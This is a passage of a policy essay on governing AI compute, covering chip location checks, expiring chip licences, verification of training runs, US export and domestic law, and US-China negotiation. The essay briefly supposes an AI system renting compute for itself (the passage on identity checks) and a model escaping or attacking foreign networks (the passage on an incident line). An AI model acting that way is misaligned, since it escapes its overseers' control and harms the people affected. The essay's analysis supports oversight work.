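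The loss of privacy is fairly small because providers already hold the billing data. Sending it to the government would still reveal commercial secrets, since a sudden jump in chip-hours may mean a company is training a new model. Identity checks could also help stop an AI system from renting compute for itself by confirming that every customer is a real legal entity, though Egan and Heim mention this benefit only in a footnote.

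### Checking where chips are

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × delay) ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Real signals travel more slowly and take indirect routes, so the chip is probably much closer. Responses to several servers narrow the area further. Ansari reports one estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. By comparison, smugglers have allegedly diverted billions of dollars' worth of chips.

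Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from Johor, which is across a narrow strait. Location verification also cannot show who is using a chip. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would pass every location check because the chips would be where the operator said they were.

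Nvidia already has software that can do this. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across sites, but would not say then whether the tool could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the free tool. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia is also setting up a national security team. It plans physical inspections too, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

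The software combines server data with measurements of delay and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is only about 1% of the chips Nvidia is thought to have made in 2025 and 2026. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, and the Megaspeed affair has already made that arrangement look unreliable.

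The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. The Secretary would choose the mechanism. The options include location signals, inspections and company statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice matters because a company's own statement adds little to the paperwork that exporters already collect.

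Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that a year is too long and that the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. The department could easily address the second objection by ordering surprise visits under the same wording.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but its new requirement for neoclouds makes the industry's objection hard to defend, at least for checks done by software.

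The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The text includes the act and two other bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

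### Operating licences that expire

A chip could also be built to work only while it holds a valid licence. In the design that Ansari describes in most detail, each chip has an allowance that falls as it computes. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority returns a licence containing the number and a new allowance, signed with a secret key. The chip checks the signature and adds the new allowance. If no licence arrives, the chip stops working or, in another design, slows to 1% of its normal speed.

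The extra circuitry would be small. The design puts 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Intel has sold processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later, which shows there is a market for something similar, although Intel's product was not designed to enforce laws.

Time-based licences would control a training run only loosely. With 30-day licences, the developer in the example could perform another 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the permit threshold, after the regulator had decided to stop the run. An allowance measured in operations would be much tighter. The regulator could divide the permitted 10^26 FLOP among the 25,000 chips and give each an allowance of 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so the run could not exceed its permit.

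But a counter would count all of a chip's computing, not only training. A chip would stop once it used up its allowance, whether on weather forecasts or on training a model. Regulators would have to issue allowances for a lot of harmless computing, or combine the counter with a way to check what the chips were doing.

Expiring licences also carry the largest security risk of these tools. A mistake at the licensing authority, or an attack on it, could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. Governments that import chips would have to trust the authority not to use this power against them. After the June order against Anthropic, some European lawmakers were already complaining of an American "kill switch". One proposal would require all or most of a group of governments to agree before certain operations went ahead. This would make abuse harder, but disagreements could delay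 an urgent shutdown.

### Verifying what a training run did

A regulator may want to know whether the developer trained the model it described, with the compute and data it declared. One way to check is to have the developer keep a transcript of the training run. At regular intervals, the developer saves a copy of the model's parameters and records which data it has just used. It also computes a short digital fingerprint of each copy and gives it to the regulator, who can use it to detect any later change to the copy. An inspector can then start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result is close enough to the next saved copy.

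The inspector doesn't have to repeat everything. Repeating 1% of the example run would take 10^24 FLOP, a little over a day on the original cluster or 39 days on 760 H100s. Inspectors could also examine records from a random sample of chips. If 1% of the 25,000 chips had done work that the developer had not reported, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of 95%:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

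Repeating the training exposes the developer's parameters and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) argue in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that chips should record only a few facts, such as snapshots of the parameters or whether a run passed a compute threshold, and not the training data. This limit is meant to protect privacy, but anyone who stole a snapshot would have the model, so it would be safer to give the regulator only fingerprints of the snapshots until an inspection. The inspection could take place on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, an idea Ansari takes from earlier work.

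Another method uses secure areas built into chips, which can run a program and produce a signed statement about it without revealing the program's contents. A developer could use one to prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a certain result. The H100 has such an area, but Ansari reports that the existing technology does not cover jobs spread over many chips. It therefore suits a small test better than a frontier training run.

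Verification tells the regulator how the developer made the model, but not whether the model is dangerous. Someone still has to test it.

### What works now and what needs research

Ansari sorts the 20 tools by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one. The table shows the tools that matter most for the example.

| Readiness | Meaning | Tools |
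|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, reports of training compute, cutting off cloud customers |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registers, location checks by software |
| Needs research | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counting of operations, chip-enforced licences, verification of training runs |
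| Speculative | Only a concept | Training that starts only when several parties sign with cryptographic keys, limits built into chips on how many can work together |

A government could therefore run a basic version of all six steps quite soon, using permits, billing records, inspectors and the threat of fines. It could not yet rely on the chips themselves to enforce a permit. This weakness is tolerable for an approval regime inside one country, where officials can enter a data centre and question its staff, but rival countries would find it harder to accept.

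Ansari's ratings are cautious where sources disagree, and one may be slightly out of date. Ansari put software location checks in the near-term group in April, but by the end of November Nvidia's tool was monitoring more than 100,000 chips. Customer checks are in the same group mainly because providers would need to coordinate, although any single provider could start immediately.

Bernabei and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the main obstacle was political rather than technical. That is fair for registers and customer checks but too optimistic for chip-enforced licences. By one estimate, leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop these licences, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, they would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034.

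By then the licences might be too late for the capabilities that worry regulators today. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 2.4 × 10^23 after five and a half years. A developer with 760 H100s could train it in nine days. The licences could still cover frontier training runs if chipmaking were still concentrated enough for governments to require them.

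Ansari argues that chips don't need to be completely secure, in answer to the common objection that no chip is when its owner has it in a laboratory. For most companies, it is enough that breaking the rules costs more than following them. For governments, tampering should leave traces that an inspector can find, as in nuclear safeguards. That seems the right standard, although nobody has yet shown that these designs meet it.

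### What American law allows at home

The US government has stronger legal powers over a data centre in Malaysia than over one in Virginia. Export law and the emergency powers behind most sanctions apply only when there is some foreign element, such as a shipment abroad or a foreign customer. Neither covers an American company that buys chips in the United States and has American staff use them there to train a model.

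| Step in the example | Data centre abroad | Data centre in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to buy chips | Export law, for covered destinations and customers | New statute |
| Customer checks | Already a condition of some export licences | Emergency powers for foreign customers, new statute for Americans |
| Location checks | Chip Security Act, if it passes | New statute |
| Permit for a large training run | Possibly a condition of an export licence | New statute |
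| Blocking release | Export law, on a disputed reading | Export law for foreign users, on the same reading; otherwise new statute |

The entry on permits abroad is an inference, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never attached such a condition. It has attached other demanding conditions, and its January rule on H200s makes Chinese buyers screen their own customers. Under the November rule, BIS reviews applications from foreign data centres case by case. Requiring large training runs to be tested for weapons and hacking abilities would suit that rule well, since BIS justifies it partly by those dangers.

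American presidents have come closest to domestic compute controls through executive orders. One from January 2021 used emergency powers to tell the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's 2023 order added reports when foreigners trained large models on American clouds. It also required American developers to report their biggest training runs, and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. For these domestic reports, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Ansari considers it a useful precedent because it showed that such reporting was administratively possible, though nobody tested how accurate the reports were. The power to require reports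 is also much weaker than the power to refuse permission.

Two bills would partly extend the government's oversight of cloud computing. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreigners' use of chips in American data centres, which the November rule leaves out. That act is not among the three chip bills that AIAIAI.FYI lists in the defence text. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Egan and Heim wanted reporting to be compulsory, and a provider has a commercial reason not to report suspicions about a large customer.

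Neither bill would require American developers to get a permit. The FRONTIER Act comes closer, since it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, but only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. To put the full example in place, Congress would have to require permits before training, require records from domestic data centres, and create a power to make their operators cut off any developer refused a permit.

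Companies might still resist in court. Bernabei and colleagues point to a 2016 dispute in which Apple refused to help the FBI get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI then paid someone else to break in, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to weaken its own product. The FBI had relied on a very general law from 1789. A modern statute that clearly required chipmakers to build in a reporting feature would give the government a stronger position, but judges could still ask whether the feature collected more information than necessary.

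### Different aims and different tests

CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, but CAISI assesses what a model can do, while BIS checks who the customer is and how much compute it wants. The November rule requires data centres and exporters to trace even a customer's indirect owners, but they do not have to find out whether anyone has tested the customer's models.

The aims of model approval and chip control can also conflict. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its mission as advancing national security and economic goals, including "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". An approval body has to be willing to delay the best model from the country's leading developer if it fails a test. If one office did both jobs, it would often have to choose between slowing an American company and preserving its lead. Europe splits the two jobs between levels of government,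 with the European Commission enforcing the AI Act and member states issuing export licences.

The offices could stay separate and still share results. A failed test could lead BIS to review the developer's access to chips abroad, and BIS could tell testers when a company was assembling an unusually large cluster. Permit checks could build on the November rule, whose exemption for software that recommends products and videos already requires some data centres to know what kind of work a Chinese customer is doing. Once permits exist, the same form could include a question about whether a training run has one.

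## Which countries would have to take part

If approval is tied to chips, countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines have to restrict sales, countries that host data centres have to find out who is using them and for what, and the home countries of frontier developers have to license the models. The United States is in all three groups. By Epoch AI's count, it has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, so an American law on large training runs could cover most of the world's compute without any treaty. The remaining 18% still matters, because a developer refused a licence needs only a small part of it.

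### The five supplier states

Belfield thinks five governments could initially control the supply of AI chips. The table gives a rough judgement of what China would gain if one of them stopped restricting sales while the other four continued.

| Government | What its companies supply | China's likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, design software, many chipmaking machines | Nvidia's best chips, almost at once |
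| Taiwan | Fabrication of most advanced chips | Better Chinese-designed chips, within a year or two |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Many more Huawei chips, within about a year |
| Netherlands | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | Denser Chinese-made chips, after several years of learning to use the machines |
| Japan | Other chipmaking machines and materials | More factory capacity, over several years |

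American law limits how far some of these suppliers could break with the controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can require licences for what TSMC and the Korean memory makers sell to China, whatever their own governments prefer, but it has let the Netherlands and Japan set their own controls on chipmaking machines shipped from their territory.

A single defector would do less damage to controls on chipmaking than to controls on finished chips. A chipmaker needs every stage of the supply chain, while a buyer of finished chips needs only one willing seller. If the Netherlands sold China its best chipmaking machines, Huawei would still be short of memory. If South Korea sold China memory instead, Huawei's processors would still be less dense than Nvidia's. But any country that imports finished chips could resell them.

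That makes a coalition of hosts much more fragile than a coalition of suppliers. Suppose each government has a 95% chance (an invented figure) of keeping its controls for ten years, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them keep their controls is then 77% for five suppliers but only 21% for 30 host countries.

Getting even a few supplier countries to act together took time. President Biden had approved the first controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), but his staff expected that they would have to force allies to comply. The United States published its rule that October, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with controls on chipmaking machines only in 2023. The delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up.

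The United States may now be the least reliable of the five. Chatham House complains that Washington relaxed controls on the H200 chip while Congress was trying to tighten them, which left the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-export from the United States is the largest source of diverted chips, and they point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

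### What would make host countries enforce the rules

Host countries compete for data centres. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* expects operators to go wherever power is cheap, obstacles are few and governments offer incentives. It warns that every new site is another place from which chips can be diverted. A government that checks data-centre tenants strictly may lose new sites to countries that are less strict.

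Malaysia has a lot to lose either way. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit, around $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Some of those projects depend on demand from Chinese companies, and all that use Nvidia's chips need American permission.

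When the two conflicted in November, Malaysia sided with the chip supplier. On 18 November, a day before the new American rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially explained the rule's requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Six days later it urged operators to cut links with Megaspeed and the six other companies that BIS had just blacklisted, two of them Malaysian (Hürriyet Daily News, *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US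 blacklisted firms*).

This is good evidence that a host country will help enforce another country's rule if it fears losing future chips. But notices and advice are easy for a government to issue. A better test will come in February 2027, when operators that already serve large Chinese customers will need American licences.

The Gulf states have more to bargain with, because they bring money and energy as well as land. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that they also want a major role in AI. In a 2024 deal, the company G42 got chips in return for reducing its ties to China. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* later questioned whether the United Arab Emirates would follow similar rules under Trump and whether BIS had the staff to enforce them.

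The terms later became more demanding. The Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment and invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). In November 2025 two Gulf companies got American permission to import up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer using all of them for one training run would pass 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. The reported conditions cover security, Chinese suppliers and investment, but none requires anyone to test a model.

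BIS considered turning bargains like this into a worldwide system. Under a draft that leaked in early March 2026, a buyer of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, one of Nvidia's best chips, would have faced fairly light checks. A larger buyer would have needed prior approval and might have had to disclose its tenants and the design of the models they were training. Buying more than 200,000 chips would have required security assurances from the host government and a "matching investment" in American AI from the buyer. The White House distanced itself from the draft, and the government withdrew it on 13 March. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, worried that the administration wanted bargaining power over allies more than security.

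Khan's objection matters for an approval regime because a host country that has paid for its chips with investment has reason to think the deal is complete, and may resist a later demand to check its tenants' permits. Safety conditions would be easier to defend if they were in the original agreement and applied to every country.

Host countries could also lose less business under a permit system than under the present rules. About a third of Southeast Asia's main data-centre capacity has Chinese links, Garcia Herrero found, so a rule based on where customers have their headquarters puts much of the region's business at risk. If the rule required only a permit for each large training run, the region would lose only the customers that could not get one. This would work only if Chinese developers could apply for a permit that both Washington and the host country trusted, so China would have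 to take part.

### China as a target and a regulator

China already reviews public AI services before launch, so it has officials and procedures that could also cover dangerous capabilities. But it has shown little interest in slowing development. In September 2026, after the heads of several American companies called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the response reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position, and that Beijing may reconsider once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models (Leicht and Singer, 2026, in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

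President Trump also rejected a slowdown the same weekend because he wanted to stay ahead of China, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. At the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi Jinping proposed a China-led open-source AI network for developing countries. A government that can download good Chinese models has less to gain from joining an American-led chip club, although it would still need some chips to run them.

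The Fudan paper sets out a Chinese case against controls run from Washington, in which, it says, America "designs the chips, sets the rules, and captures the rents". It argues that the United States now allocates chips in return for political and economic alignment instead of treating them as ordinary goods, so a country's ability to train its own frontier model might depend on the White House. The paper objects especially to American officials inspecting data centres in other countries, which it considers a challenge to the host's judicial sovereignty and data security. It says such inspections would turn a data centre in Europe or Southeast Asia into an American "enclave".

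The paper criticises a draft that never took effect, and it does not explain how anyone should stop a dangerous model. It objects to who decides. Certification by an international body, as Trager and colleagues propose, would partly address this objection, as would inspections by the host country's own officials. A permit from BIS would not, because BIS also says its mission includes keeping America's technological lead.

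### Two plans for a mutual slowdown

The September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei wanted export controls to continue in the meantime, and he conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be unachievable, according to Hsiao.

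The order reflects what Amodei thinks is feasible, and China would not have to do anything until late in the sequence. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". That makes it easier to persuade the US government to accept the plan, but harder to persuade the Chinese government.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or restricting the trade that China's AI industry depends on, so that Beijing would prefer a mutual slowdown to racing under tighter restrictions. The United States would give up its controls only in exchange for an agreement, much as a country gives up weapons only under an arms treaty.

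Whether a deal leaves China second depends on what the two sides limit. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. If both countries made every developer wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next, China would still be about seven months behind. If both agreed to stop at a certain level of capability, Chinese developers would reach it about seven months after the Americans and then be level with them. A shared cap on capability therefore fits Goldstein and Salib's condition much better than a shared delay. But the cap would also end the American lead while it was in force, which Amodei's plan tries to avoid.

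The threat works only if Beijing believes that Washington will tighten controls if China refuses and relax them if it complies. The promise to relax them is harder to believe after four years in which Washington has tightened and loosened the rules for other reasons, including trade talks and lost sales. A president could also struggle to lift controls that Congress had written into law, so a law that stops negotiators from allowing chip sales for too little in return would also need to set out what China could do to get the chips.

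China can also threaten to restrict exports. In the 2025 truce, the United States suspended its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. In return, China agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, effectively removing some controls it had maintained since 2023, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The two governments can therefore trade one export control for another, and throttling could easily end in a bargain over minerals that does not restrict AI development.

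### Where diplomacy stands

Trump and Xi's Washington summit in September ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments then said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both official statements. The passages are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI", and neither mentions chips or compute.

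An incident line between the two governments could still help. If a model escaped or attacked foreign networks, either government could quickly tell the other that it was not deliberate. But the line would be used only after something had gone wrong, and it would not commit either side to reviewing models beforehand.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new limits on renting chips took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought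 the new curbs would test the two countries' truce.

Two wider initiatives have also given chips and compute no role so far, according to press reports. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, and the signatories The Next Web named include none of the other four governments that supply the chips. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

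Diplomats therefore discuss safety and chips in separate talks. That may make early agreements easier, since Beijing would probably refuse a hotline that was tied to export controls. But a deal like Goldstein and Salib's would have to cover both, and no government has publicly proposed one.

### Leverage now or later

Restricting chip sales gives Washington something to offer Beijing, but it also encourages China to make its own chips so that it won't need the offer. Rhodium Group's projections suggest how much timing matters. With strict enforcement, the American lead in compute would be 12-fold in 2027. By 2030 it would be 17-fold if China's chip output grew slowly, or fivefold if it grew quickly.

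Suppose that this lead is a fair measure of American bargaining power. Waiting from 2027 to 2030 would then pay off only if slow growth were at least 58% likely:

17p + 5(1 − p) = 12, so p = 7 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.58

Nobody knows the probability, and compute is a crude measure of leverage. A government with a 17-fold lead might also see no reason to negotiate. Still, by this calculation it is better to seek a deal in the next few years unless there is good evidence that China's chipmakers will keep struggling.

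Some of the harm from denying China chips has already happened. Washington began allowing H200 sales to China in January 2026, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later testified that no sales had been completed and that China's own policy was an obstacle, according to the Washington Times opinion article *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China American chips*. If Beijing will pursue self-reliance anyway, keeping the controls does less additional harm than Huang suggests, but access to chips is also a weaker reward than Goldstein and Salib need. Chinese developers clearly want American chips, since they rent and smuggle them, but Beijing would have to sign the agreement.

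The Fudan paper helps explain Beijing's reluctance. It argues that a complete cut-off could speed up the development of domestic substitutes, whereas selling limited numbers of weaker chips could keep competitors in a "long-term follower position" at lower cost. A Chinese official who accepts this will see the offer of chips as another way of holding China back. Guaranteeing supply for many years would make the offer more convincing, but it would also leave Washington with less to withhold if China broke the agreement.

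Controls on chipmaking machines ease this problem somewhat. As long as China cannot make enough good chips itself, the coalition can sell it finished chips on conditions and still have something to withhold later. This gives the Netherlands and Japan more influence over a future deal than their small role in today's talks suggests. They would have to keep refusing to sell machines to one of their largest customers while American companies resumed selling it chips. Before agreeing, they would probably want a say in the conditions or a share of the gains.
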